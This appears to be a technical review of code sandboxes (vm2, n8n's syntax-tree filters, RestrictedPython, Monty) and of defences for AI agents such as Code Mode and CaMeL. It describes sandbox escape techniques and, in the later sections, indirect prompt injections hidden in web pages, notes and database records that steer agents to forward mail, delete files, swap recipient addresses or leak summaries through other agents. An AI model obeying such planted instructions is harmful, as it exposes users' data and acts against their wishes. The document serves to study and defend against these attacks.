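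The membrane also forwarded guests' writes to the host's built-in prototypes. Version 3.11.0 blocked writes to `Object.prototype`, `Array.prototype` and others. According to a later advisory, guests could still change the prototypes of typed arrays, which hold raw numbers.

**Incomplete blacklists.** NodeVM, a variant of vm2, lets guests load Node's modules for files, networking and other services. A host can permit only the modules it names, or all modules except those it names. vm2 also keeps its own blacklist of modules that would let a guest escape, but OSV's *CVE-2026-47140* (2026) reports that two were missing from it. Hosts' own exceptions could also be incomplete, since blocking the file module by name left a second module available with many of the same functions.

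Version 3.12.1 fixed another missing entry, this time for the module that starts other programs. In May 2026 the project's documentation had said that permitting all modules included this one by design, and that nobody should treat such a configuration as a sandbox. By the end of the year an advisory had classed the same behaviour as a vulnerability.

vm2 wraps modules in read-only proxies, so a guest cannot replace their functions. But any function the guest is permitted to call runs with all the rights of the host process. GitLab's list includes two modules whose calls even a perfect membrane would have allowed: one for encrypted connections, which let guests change which certificates the whole process trusted, and one for databases, which could load compiled code into the host.

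**Unsafe settings and defaults.** The flaw that GitLab reported began with an example in vm2's documentation that let guests load files from too broad a folder. By default, vm2 also loaded those files with Node's ordinary loader, which gave them the host's authority. In GitLab's tests, version 3.11.7 blocked the reported attack. But hosts that permit too broad a folder remain at risk, so GitLab advises them to list only the files they need and to make vm2 load those files inside the sandbox. vm2's command-line tool used the same default and, according to another advisory, provided no isolation.

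Another setting lets guests create their own sandboxes. *vm2* (Sinha, 2026) reported that the outer sandbox's restrictions on modules did not apply to the inner one. Version 3.11.1 rejected one contradictory combination of settings and version 3.11.4 rejected several more, but a later advisory describes a combination that was still accepted. The documentation now calls this setting an "escape hatch" and warns against using it for untrusted code.

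**Checks on the wrong form of a value.** vm2 used to check a file's path as the guest wrote it, but Node then followed symbolic links that could lead outside the permitted folder. FBJS had a similar gap between check and use. Since version 3.11.0, vm2 follows the links before it checks the path.

Node 26 enabled a WebAssembly feature whose promises connect directly to the host's built-ins, without a proxy, so vm2 now removes that feature too. SES had a similar problem when browsers added the `import` expression, and vm2's developers likewise must check each new version of Node for such connections.

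### Repairs that did not hold

Several of the 2026 flaws bypassed earlier fixes. One of the twelve reported in May bypassed a fix from 2023, and OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) describes another bypass, published in August. GitLab's list has more than 40 entries for 2026 and four for 2023. The tenfold increase overstates any decline in vm2's security, because some entries describe crashes or minor leaks and more people were searching for flaws, some with AI tools. Still, the 2026 count indicates that many flaws had remained after years of patching.

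The developers have also begun to write down general rules, which they call defence invariants. One is that no object visible to the guest may have a prototype chain that leads to the host without a proxy in between. Caja's reviewers had asked for this kind of map, which gives developers something to check besides individual attacks. Writing down a rule does not prove that the code follows it. One rule stated that vm2 wrapped errors stored in the `cause` property of other errors, but the code did not do this, and a guest could escape through that property.

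### Patching or separating

vm2's developers do not promise that the library is secure. The documentation of vm2 says that new bypasses "will likely be discovered in the future" and that nobody should rely on the library as their only defence. It recommends vm2 mainly for code from relatively trusted sources, such as plug-ins by vetted authors, when the host needs close integration with the guest and fast, synchronous calls. For code that any user may submit, it strongly recommends stronger isolation.

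GitLab similarly recommends running untrusted code in containers or separate processes. The security company Semgrep, quoted in The Hacker News, calls the `vm` model "problematic" and considers isolated-vm a more solid foundation. Haynes (2026), in *Heaps of Built-ins*, notes that AI agent frameworks now routinely run code written by models, and argues that a longer blocklist will not solve the problem.

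So the two sides largely agree about hostile guests, but they still disagree about whether vm2 is worth maintaining. The best argument for maintaining it is that discontinuing the library in 2023 did not make its users leave, and those who stayed had no official fixes for two years. But new releases may encourage people to keep using vm2 for guests that its documentation says it should not run. GitLab points out that a broken sandbox still looks fine to the developer who installed it.

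The alternatives separate host and guest in different ways. The speeds below are the vm2 project's own rankings, which it gives without measurements.

| Alternative | What separates host and guest | Speed | Sharing objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| isolated-vm | Separate engine instances in one process | Fast | Copies of data, or handles to objects on the other side |
| Separate process or worker thread | A process boundary, or a thread with its own engine instance | Medium | Messages, which both sides must encode and decode |
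| Container or virtual machine | The operating system or simulated hardware | Slow, with extra time to start | Messages |
| Managed service | Another company's computers | Depends on the network | Messages over the network |

isolated-vm is the work of Marcel Laverdet, who had earlier presented FBJS for Facebook. It uses isolates, which are instances of the V8 engine that each have their own memory for objects. JavaScript in one isolate cannot hold a direct reference to an object in another, so there is no prototype chain to follow from the guest to the host. The cost is convenience. If a guest passes `entry` to `api.push`, the host normally receives a copy, and later changes to the original have no effect on it. The copy also has no getters that could run guest code while the host reads it.

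Isolates still share a process, so a memory bug in V8 could let a guest escape, and Spectre attacks remain a concern. The vm2 project warns that isolated-vm is in maintenance mode and that its users must update V8 themselves. A separate process contains memory bugs better, but the guest normally has to wait for a reply before it can use the result of a call. That process can also open files and network connections unless the operating system confines it. As with WebAssembly imports, the functions that the host offers must still be safe when a hostile guest calls them.

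A host that needs only `api.push` loses little by switching, because log entries are easy to copy. vm2 is most convenient for hosts that share large networks of objects, but its membrane has to wrap every one of those objects correctly.

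## n8n and the filtering of syntax trees

vm2 edits its guests' source only where proxies cannot do the job. n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, relied on such editing as its main defence against one kind of guest code. Its users build workflows out of ready-made steps called nodes. One node might receive a form, the next might ask a language model to summarise it, and a third might post the summary in a chat channel. n8n stores the passwords and keys for all the systems involved. Cohen (2026), in *Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n*, cites n8n's own figure of more than 230,000 organisations using the platform.

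Users can add code in expressions and in the Code node. An expression is a short piece of JavaScript in a node's settings, such as `{{ $json.email.toLowerCase() }}`, which converts an email address to lowercase. The Code node runs longer scripts in JavaScript or Python. Anyone with permission to edit workflows can write either, and a workflow imported from a shared template may contain a stranger's code.

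Until the summer of 2026, n8n by default ran expressions in its main process, which holds the key to all stored credentials. *n8n Sandbox Escape* (Cohen, 2026) reports that an attacker who used an expression to escape the sandbox could take a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI services. The attacker could also route the company's requests to these services through another server and copy every prompt and answer, while the workflows kept working normally.

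### Trees and text searches

A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, which records what role each word plays. For `log.length` the tree looks like this:

```
MemberExpression
  object:   Identifier "log"
  property: Identifier "length"
```

Adding spaces or a comment around the dot does not change the tree. `log["length"]` produces almost the same tree, with a string in the last line. If the word `length` occurs in a sentence or as the name of a variable, it appears as a different kind of node, so a checker can ignore it.

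A text search cannot make these distinctions. n8n also runs a text search, which rejects any expression where the word `constructor` follows a dot. It would reject an expression that mentions a file called `site.constructor.pdf`, but it misses `o["constructor"]`, which the tree-based check catches.

Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, and Cohen describe how n8n treated an expression:

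1. It prepared the global variables that the expression could use. `Object`, `Array` and `Math` stayed, while `eval`, `Function` and `require` did not. `process`, the Node object through which a program can start other programs, gave way to a copy that held little more than version numbers.
2. It ran the text search.
3. A library called Tournament parsed the expression. Wherever the expression used a name it had not declared, such as `process`, the library substituted a lookup in the prepared variables.
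4. It rewrote function calls so that `this` referred to an almost empty object.
5. It rejected property names on a blacklist, such as `constructor` and `prototype`, and put a run-time check around computed names.
6. It turned the tree back into source code and ran it.

n8n uses the combination of filter, rewriting and wrappers that Maffeis and colleagues had proved safe for an older version of JavaScript. But researchers kept finding omissions in n8n's checks.

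### Constructs that the JavaScript checks missed

The table lists the main disclosures and their severity scores out of 10. The last two scores use a newer version of the scale, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Flaw | Made public in 2026 | Severity | Fixed in version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-0863, Python | 18 January | 8.5 | 1.123.14, 2.3.5, 2.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-1470, expressions | 27 January | 9.9 | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 |
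| CVE-2026-25049, expressions | 4 February | 10.0 | 2.4.0, according to Cohen |
| CVE-2026-27577, expressions | 25 February | 9.4 | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-72765, expressions | July | 8.7 | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |

The oldest of these is CVE-2026-25049, which Cohen's team at Pillar Security reported on 21 December 2025. The checker rejected blacklisted property names in ordinary quotation marks but not in backquotes, which JavaScript also accepts. It controlled `this` in ordinary functions but not in arrow functions, which have a shorter syntax. These gaps let a guest use a blacklisted feature of the V8 engine that exposes objects from outside the sandbox.

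n8n released a patch on 23 December that covered names in backquotes. A day later, Pillar had a way around it. JavaScript has built-in functions that define or look up a property when a program passes them its name as an argument. In the tree, this is a function call with a string among its arguments, and n8n checked names only where the tree showed a property access.

Maffeis and colleagues listed three forms of explicit access, but they worked from the 1999 standard. The 2009 edition added several functions that also provide such access. Cohen advises developers to block these functions and to check call arguments as well. Checking arguments in the syntax tree still misses names computed at run time, whereas a wrapper around each function would receive the final name.

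n8n worked with Pillar on a broader repair, which came out in version 2.4.0 in January along with fixes for other people's findings. n8n's *Security Advisory* on further exploits of the expression engine gives later versions as safe: 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.2. Version 2.4.0 was in any case still open to CVE-2026-1470.

That flaw came from the `with` statement, an old feature that the JavaScript standard discourages. Here is a harmless use of it:

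```
with (point) { sum = x + y; }
```

If `point` has properties called `x` and `y`, this line adds them. The tree shows `x` as a bare name whether it is a property or a variable, because that depends on what `point` contains when the program runs. n8n's checker treated a name the expression had declared as a variable, but inside a `with` statement the same name could refer to a blacklisted property.

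Facebook, ADsafe and Caja had all banned `with` by 2009, and strict mode does not allow it. Nehorai, of the security company JFrog, suspects that n8n overlooked the statement because hardly anyone still uses it. n8n's checker now rejects every `with` statement, according to Miggo's *CVE-2026-1470*.

Pillar's next finding, CVE-2026-27577, was in the step that replaces undeclared names. The rewriter decided whether to replace a name by looking up the kind of syntax node that contained it in a list of more than 130 kinds. It replaced the name for about 30 of them and left it alone for the rest. The list lacked the spread element, three dots that copy the contents of one object into another. The rewriter also left names alone in any kind of node not on the list, so a name in a spread element still referred to Node's real object.

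n8n's developers had some reason to think the list was complete. They wrote the rewriter in TypeScript, whose compiler can warn if such a list leaves out a case. But the type definitions they used did not include the spread element among the possible cases, so the compiler gave no warning. The nine security fixes in version 2.4.0 did not help either, Cohen explains, because they strengthened checks that run after this step.

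In July, the security company Security Joes tested the February repair and found another such gap. The rewriter's list included the construct, the short form of an arrow function, but among the kinds to leave unchanged. The escape also relied on a gap like the one Pillar had found on Christmas Eve, a built-in function that takes a property name as an argument. Security Joes pointed out that n8n had no tests for either condition, according to The Hacker News' *n8n Sandbox Escape Lets Workflow Editors Run OS Commands* (2026). The Hacker News compared the source files itself and confirmed the gap in the rewriter but not the rest of the attack. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72765* lists the flaw under the number it later received.

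A later flaw again involved built-ins shared by the host and the guest. The old expression engine used the standard function `JSON.stringify` to write strings into the code it generated. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) explains that an expression could replace this function and so insert its own code into what the engine generated later. Even a tree check without bugs would not have prevented this if its rules let the guest change a built-in that the host relied on.

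For a time, an attacker didn't need an account. Some n8n forms display a visitor's answer on the next page, for example to thank the visitor by name. n8n inserted the answer into the page and then searched the result for expressions to run, so it ran any expression the visitor had typed. Pillar found more than 50,000 forms on the internet that might be vulnerable. n8n stopped searching the result in February. Cohen notes that without this fix, strangers could still have used expressions to read workflow data, even if the sandbox had no flaws.

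### Inspection in Python

A JavaScript function keeps the variables it uses to itself, which is why Caja could treat a function as a capability. Python functions offer no such privacy. The log looks like this in Python:

```
log = []

def push(x):
    log.append(x)
```

`push` has an attribute that contains all the global variables of the module where it was defined, including `log`. A guest that receives only `push` but may read any attribute can therefore get `log` too.

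Debuggers and other tools depend on this kind of inspection, and Python supports it nearly everywhere. From any value, code can reach its class, then the parent classes, and finally `object`, the ancestor of every class, which can list the classes derived from it. The methods of those classes give access to the modules that defined them, and some of those modules can open files or start programs. A guest that starts with only the number 5 can reach most of the interpreter this way, so removing dangerous functions does not stop the guest from finding them again.

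n8n's Python checker parses each script and by default refuses all imports. It also withholds 22 built-in functions, including `open`, `eval` and `getattr`, which reads an attribute whose name the program computes. The tree check refuses risky attributes that a script names directly.

CVE-2026-0863 got around these rules through string formatting. Python lets a program write

```
"{0.year}".format(date)
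```

to insert the year of a date into a text. The tree for this line contains a string and a call to `format`, but no access to `year`, because Python interprets the part in braces only when the program runs. Formatting alone gives the guest a description of an object, not the object itself. However, since version 3.10, when a program asks for an attribute that does not exist, the resulting error includes a reference to the object that lacks it. Nehorai used formatting and this error together to get at objects that the checker was meant to block.

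Nehorai presents the flaw as an example of how changes to a language can undo a filter's assumptions. That is a real danger, but this feature was already in Python when n8n wrote its rules. Python 3.10, which introduced it, came out in 2021, and n8n introduced its native Python runner only in 2025.

NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes a later flaw in the Python sandbox, which did not sufficiently restrict certain built-in objects. VulnCheck's *n8n* describes another, a bypass of the syntax tree check that became public in June, and classifies it as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

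### Python's restricted mode and RestrictedPython

Python once had a restricted mode. A module called `rexec` gave guest code safe substitutes for the dangerous built-ins, and the interpreter blocked that code from reading some of the attributes used for inspection. In 2001, version 2.2 reorganised how types and classes work, which created new ways around these restrictions. Python's developers saw no easy way to close them, so they disabled `rexec` in version 2.3, in 2003, and left it out of Python 3.

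RestrictedPython, which comes from the web application server Zope, works on the guest's source instead. It parses a script, rejects some constructs, and replaces each access to an attribute or an item with a call to a guard, a function that the host provides. Take this script:

```
name = customer.name
first = orders[0]
customer.note = first.title
```

RestrictedPython turns it into the equivalent of:

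```
name = _getattr_(customer, "name")
first = _getitem_(orders, 0)
_write_(customer).note = _getattr_(first, "title")
```

In the last line, `_write_` can return the customer, return a wrapper that checks each change, or raise an error. Scripts may not use names that begin with an underscore, so they cannot replace the guards or directly name most of the attributes that Python uses for inspection.

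Unlike Facebook's `idx`, `_getattr_` receives the object as well as the name, so the host can set different rules for different kinds of object. But the host must choose these rules, and a guard that returns every attribute the guest code requests provides no protection.

RestrictedPython also handles unfamiliar syntax more safely than n8n's JavaScript rewriter, which let the spread element through unchanged. RestrictedPython rejects any script containing a kind of node it has no rule for, so new Python syntax stays unavailable to guests until a maintainer has considered it.

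Guards cover only the accesses written in the guest's own source. When a program formats a string, the interpreter reads the attributes itself, and no rewriter can insert a guard there. RestrictedPython's maintainers fixed escapes through string formatting in 2023 and a leak involving the object reference in Python's attribute errors in 2024, so the hazards behind CVE-2026-0863 were public well before Nehorai found them in n8n. The maintainers warn in their documentation that RestrictedPython is not a complete sandbox. Some developers of AI agents have taken the more drastic approach of writing a new interpreter without inspection features.

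### Moving guests out of the main process

n8n had started to separate scripts from the host before these disclosures. It released version 2.0 on 8 December 2025, as NewReleases' *2.0.0 (2025-12-08)* (2025) records. n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* explains that all Code node scripts now go to a task runner, a separate process that receives a script as a message, runs it and returns the result.

The same release dropped Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, which n8n had previously used to run scripts. Researchers at Cyera had escaped from n8n's Pyodide sandbox through a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.9, according to The Hacker News' *New n8n Vulnerability (9.9 CVSS) Lets Authenticated Users Execute System Commands* (2026). WebAssembly confines a guest's memory, but Pyodide also lets Python code use JavaScript objects outside that memory.

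The protection that the separate process provides depends on the runner's mode. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process under the same user account. A script that escapes has the same access to files and credentials as n8n, and n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this mode "insecure by design". In external mode, the runner runs in its own container, and an attacker needs another flaw to reach the host.

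The later escapes fit this description. OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) describe Python flaws from May and June that let attackers run arbitrary code, but only in the runner's container. The container doesn't protect scripts from one another, and NVD warns that an attacker there might interfere with other tasks. OSV's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) reports a similar escape from the JavaScript runner's sandbox, with a severity score of 9.4.

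According to n8n's *Task runners*, internal mode was still the default in late 2026. n8n tells users to choose external mode for any serious work and has deprecated internal mode from version 3.0, which was in early access in November. n8n wrote in its version 2.0 notes that Python scripts would work only in external mode, but Nehorai found that they also ran in internal mode.

n8n took longer to isolate expressions. Task runners did not cover them, so attackers who exploited the flaws of January, February and July all gained the rights of the main process. Since version 2.35.0, the server by default runs each expression in a V8 isolate, with limits of five seconds and 128 megabytes, according to n8n's *Expression engine*. Administrators can instead choose QuickJS compiled to WebAssembly, the same combination that Figma adopted in 2019. The tree checks remain as an inner layer, as Socket's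 *@n8n/expression-runtime* shows, but code that gets past them can no longer reach Node's functions.

This largely follows Cohen's advice in February to use isolates, WebAssembly or separate processes because rewriting syntax trees "will always have edge cases". Maffeis and colleagues proved that filtering and rewriting can be complete for a fixed language, so Cohen's claim is too strong in general. But n8n is meant to accept nearly all of a language that keeps growing, on an engine with nonstandard features, and the record supports Cohen's claim in that case.

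The isolate still needs a bridge to fetch workflow data from the host, and that code must be correct. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) reports that an expression could use the way the new engine read array elements to obtain one of the host's built-ins and alter the prototype that the main process used. The reported result was a crash, not control of the server.

n8n also evaluates expressions in the user's browser, to preview results while somebody edits a workflow. There the old engine is still the default, with no isolation from the rest of the page. n8n has offered QuickJS for the editor since version 2.41.0 and recommends it, but administrators have to switch it on.

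## CaMeL and interpreters for code written by AI agents

People write most of the code that n8n runs, whereas an AI agent runs code written by a language model. This is often a new program for each request, and usually nobody reads it before it runs.

Early agents called their tools one at a time. The model wrote the name of a tool and its arguments, the software around the model made the call, and the result went into the model's context, the text it reads before it writes anything more. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a user who wants the transcript of a meeting copied from Google Drive into a sales record. The model has to read the transcript and then write all of it out again as an argument. For a two-hour meeting this can add 50,000 tokens,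 the fragments of words in which models read and write and for which providers charge. A program does the same job in two lines, shown here with simplified names:

```
const doc = await drive.getDocument("meeting");
await sales.updateRecord("lead", { notes: doc.text });
```

The transcript now goes from one service to the other without passing through the model. The model can also look up only the tool descriptions it needs, which in Anthropic's example cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes Cloudflare's version and adds that models are better at writing programs than at making tool calls, because their training data includes code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls.

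### Tools as functions, keys with the host

Code Mode works as follows:

1. The host converts the tools of each connected MCP server into a set of typed functions, with comments that explain them, and puts these descriptions into the model's context.
2. The model writes a program that uses the functions.
3. The host runs the program in a new V8 isolate, the kind of separate engine instance that n8n adopted for expressions. Inside it, the ordinary functions for reaching the internet raise errors.
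4. When the program calls a tool, the call goes to a supervisor outside the isolate, which adds the user's access token and forwards the request.
5. When the program ends, everything it printed goes back to the model.

The functions are object capabilities, because a program can use a service only if the host has given it the function for that service. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), the company's portals, which give agents one address for many MCP servers, now use this method by default. Anthropic's hosted agents similarly keep tokens away from the model. The user's tokens stay in a vault and the platform adds them to each connection, as Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* explains.

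Varda and Pai conclude that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys", which is true of the keys the supervisor holds. But a program allowed to read an email can pass on any password in that email. Anthropic describes a further precaution for personal data. The software that connects the agent to its tools can replace names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders before the model sees them, then restore the real values when a program passes them to another tool.

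The fifth step is the main reason to distrust the code even if the user is honest. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the first program fetches the page and prints it. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the page for AI systems to forward the reader's private mail. The model processes this instruction in the same context as the user's request and may follow it when it writes the next program. Through this attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker can influence the code that the host runs without sending the host any code.

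An attacker can also exploit the comments in the first step, because the operator of each MCP server supplies them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that use such descriptions to steer a model before it has called any tool.

Even a perfect isolate would not stop the program that forwards the mail, because the program needs only the functions the user wanted the agent to have, which read and send mail. The host must either keep hostile text away from the model that writes the program or check what the program does with its data.

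### A planner that never reads the note

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does both. It builds on Willison's proposal to use two models. The first, here called the planner, reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The second, the reader, handles untrusted text and has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and records where each value came from.

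Suppose a user writes: "Send the quarterly report to Bob. His address is in my meeting note." With invented function names, the planner's program might be:

```
note = read_file("meeting-note.txt")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", note)
report = read_file("quarterly-report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The planner writes all four lines before anything has opened the note. The interpreter then runs them:

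1. It reads the note and records its origin, a file that other people can edit.
2. It gives the note and the question to the reader, which returns an address. The address gets the same origin as the note.
3. It fetches the report and records who may read it, in this case the user, Bob and Carol.
4. Before it calls `send_email`, it runs a policy on the arguments and their records.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, describes these policies as Python functions that the interpreter evaluates at each call. A simple one for this example would be:

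```
def may_send(to, attachment):
    return to.value in attachment.readers
```

Bob is among the report's readers, so the email goes out. Now suppose somebody adds two lines to the note. One tells the agent to delete the user's files, and the other falsely gives Bob's new address as one belonging to an outsider called Eve. Both may mislead the reader. The first line has no effect, because the program contains no call that deletes files and the reader cannot add one. The second can put Eve's address in `address`, but the policy then blocks the call because Eve is not among the report's readers.

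If a program combines values, the interpreter has to combine their records too. A cautious rule for any operation f is:

sources(f(a, b)) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(f(a, b)) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

For example, if the program pastes a line from a private salary list into the report, only the user may read the result, so the policy no longer lets Bob receive it.

CoreScript's cookie policy restricted every later request to another domain, even if the request had nothing to do with the cookie. CaMeL keeps a record for each value, so it can refuse one email and allow another.

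Someone has to decide how strict the policies should be. A host might require that addresses come from the user or the company directory. This would also stop an attacker from replacing Bob's address with Carol's, a swap the policy above allows. But it would refuse the legitimate request too, because the correct address comes from the same editable note.

### Programs that let the data choose

Untrusted data can still influence which part of a program runs. If the planner writes "if the note mentions a delay, email Carol, otherwise email Bob", whoever wrote the note decides who gets the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a failure, because the planner wrote both branches.

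This distinction breaks down if the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that the planner twice responded to such a request by writing a loop that read the file and had a branch for each available tool. In effect, the planner had written a small interpreter for whatever language the file's author used. Every branch was part of the original program, but the file's contents could trigger any of them. The attack succeeded because these runs had no policies. A policy on payments could have stopped a payment, but no mechanism can follow the file's instructions as the user asked and also prevent them from influencing the agent.

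### AgentDojo results with and without policies

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank account and a travel agency. Attackers pursue 35 goals through instructions hidden in the data. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, two injections were scored as successful in the original evaluation of CaMeL. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, a kind of attack that Debenedetti and colleagues had not meant to cover. The other was a scoring error, because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word and the attacker's words in the quotation were counted as a success.

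*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on the benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

*The LLMbda Calculus* compares CaMeL with its policies on and off. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. The paper reports that an alternative system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without the loss of usefulness.

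Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched the policies off, but almost no attacks succeeded in their tests. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. The percentages that succeeded were:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
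| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two results probably differ because the attacks were different. A program fixed in advance defeats an injection that asks for an extra action, like the line about deleting files, but only a policy can catch one that changes a value the program was already going to use, like Bob's address.

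The table also shows that we can now learn little about the strongest models from this benchmark, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model is immune, because in a large study, attackers who adapted their methods to the model had some success against every leading model. For such models, the case for CaMeL rests more on the argument about its design than on these percentages.

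### What the separation costs

CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so it can't work out the format by looking at the result, as an ordinary agent can. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore gave every tool a full description of its return values, as Debenedetti and colleagues had done.

Even with these descriptions, CaMeL lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Models that are better at programming seem to have less trouble writing code without seeing what the tools return.

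CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared defences on AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o and found that, in the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, more than any other defence tested.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see what appears after each click, so its program must anticipate what might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner wrote about three times as many tokens as the model that viewed the screen did across all its calls. The run of 17 tasks cost $5.40, or $11.57 with one added consistency check.

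*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of restricted Python because it is harder to prove where data can go in a language with exceptions, variables without fixed types, and inspection features like those that caused trouble for n8n's Python filter. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and types that record where data came from. *CaMeLoT* keeps the planner's program but checks it against rules before it runs. Other systems take this approach further by using a type checker.

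### Text that becomes an instruction again

Many products divide work among several agents, with one agent giving the others instructions in plain language. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL in every agent does not protect the whole group. In their example, a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent, has its reader summarise the data, and then instructs a messaging agent:

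```
messaging_agent("Send this summary to Julie: " + summary)
```

An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treat it as untrusted data, and their programs do not change. But the messaging agent receives the whole string, including the attacker's instruction, as a request from its user. Its planner therefore writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to an outside address.

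An agent that accepts plain-language instructions is much like `eval`. The coordinating agent's interpreter had recorded that `summary` came from the database, but it did not pass that record along with the text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the weakness is general, assuming users can ask for any sequence of tool calls and pass the result of one to the next. If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted text has another agent below it, a user can ask it to use the text as an instruction for the lower agent. If it has an agent above it, the upper agent can fetch the text and send it back down as a new instruction. In both cases, untrusted text determines what some planner writes.

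Their repair gives each call between agents two arguments:

```
messaging_agent(
    message="Send the content to the recipient.",
    variables={"recipient": "Julie", "content": summary})
```

The receiving planner reads only `message`, though its program can also use the variables, which keep their records of origin. The interpreter rejects any call in which `message` depends on a tool's output, so the first agent's planner cannot bypass the rule by mistake. This stopped the few remaining attacks in the table and lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench by only another 3.2 points.

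### Monty, an interpreter with little to forbid

CaMeL's policies apply only to calls that go through its interpreter, so a program that could open a network connection by itself would bypass them. Monty, a Python interpreter that the company Pydantic wrote in Rust, handles this part of the problem by controlling which outside functions a program can call. The host has to check the arguments.

n8n started with ordinary Python and tried to forbid its dangerous features. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes the opposite approach. Monty's interpreter contains no operation that opens a file, makes a network connection or starts another program. A guest that finds a clever route through the language's classes arrives at nothing, because the function it wants does not exist there.

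A host gives the guest access to the log like this:

```
log = []

def push(x):
    log.append(x)

session.feed_run('push("Ten points")',
                 external_lookup={"push": push})
```

When the guest calls `push`, the interpreter pauses and sends the host the function's name and its argument. The host runs the function and returns the result, and the guest continues. The function stays in the host's process, so the guest cannot inspect it to find `log`, as it could in ordinary Python.

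The host can save a stopped program as a string of bytes and resume it later, which is useful if a person has to approve a call first.

Monty also lets hosts share objects, as vm2 does, but the guest can read only the attributes and call only the methods that the host lists, and both lists start empty. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the host has set rules for that object too. An omission from Monty's lists therefore only breaks a legitimate program, whereas an object that vm2's membrane missed could let the guest escape.

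A guest can likewise open files only in directories that the host has mounted. Monty opens such a directory once and looks up every path from there, so a symbolic link cannot lead outside the directory, as one did in vm2.

By default, a guest has access to two things the host didn't explicitly grant: the time and random numbers from the operating system. If timing attacks are a concern, the host can freeze the clock.

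In return, programs have to do without much of Python. Willison (2026) had an AI coding agent examine a release in May. The agent found that large parts of standard Python were missing, but that trying to use them generally produced clean errors. It also found that the limits on time, memory and recursion worked.

Pydantic documents a gap in the time limit. The clock stops while the guest waits for the host, and a separate deadline for the host's side restarts after every call. A loop of quick calls can therefore run for a long time unless the host also limits the program's total running time or the number of calls. The library sets no such deadline by default for guests on the same machine.

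### An escape within 48 hours

In April 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a server protected only by Monty. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs did so in less than 48 hours.

Pydantic's *Hack Monty Postmortem* traces the escape to two mistakes. Rust's compiler normally rules out memory errors, but programmers can mark sections of code as unsafe and take responsibility for them. Monty had a few such sections, for speed and simplicity, and they relied on objects staying in memory while in use. The garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, did not always keep those objects. It decides what to keep by following references from a set of starting objects, and that set omitted a list that the interpreter was sorting. The collector could free the list too early, and the unsafe code would then use memory that held something else.

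Either mistake alone would probably have caused only a crash or a wrong result, but together they let guest code take over the interpreter. Keeping the set of features small did not prevent this, since even a feature as harmless as sorting a list can expose such mistakes. The trusted base includes all the code that implements the features, including memory management.

Pydantic repaired the collector's starting set, checked the other unsafe sections, and said it was confident that no memory errors remained. It also pointed out that more than a million requests had turned up only this flaw, which Anderson would have called weak evidence. Colvin (2026) is more careful in *Hack Monty 2*, conceding that 1.5 million requests do not cover everything an attacker might try. The second contest opened on 30 May with a $10,000 prize, and nobody escaped, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 &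 Round 2 results*.

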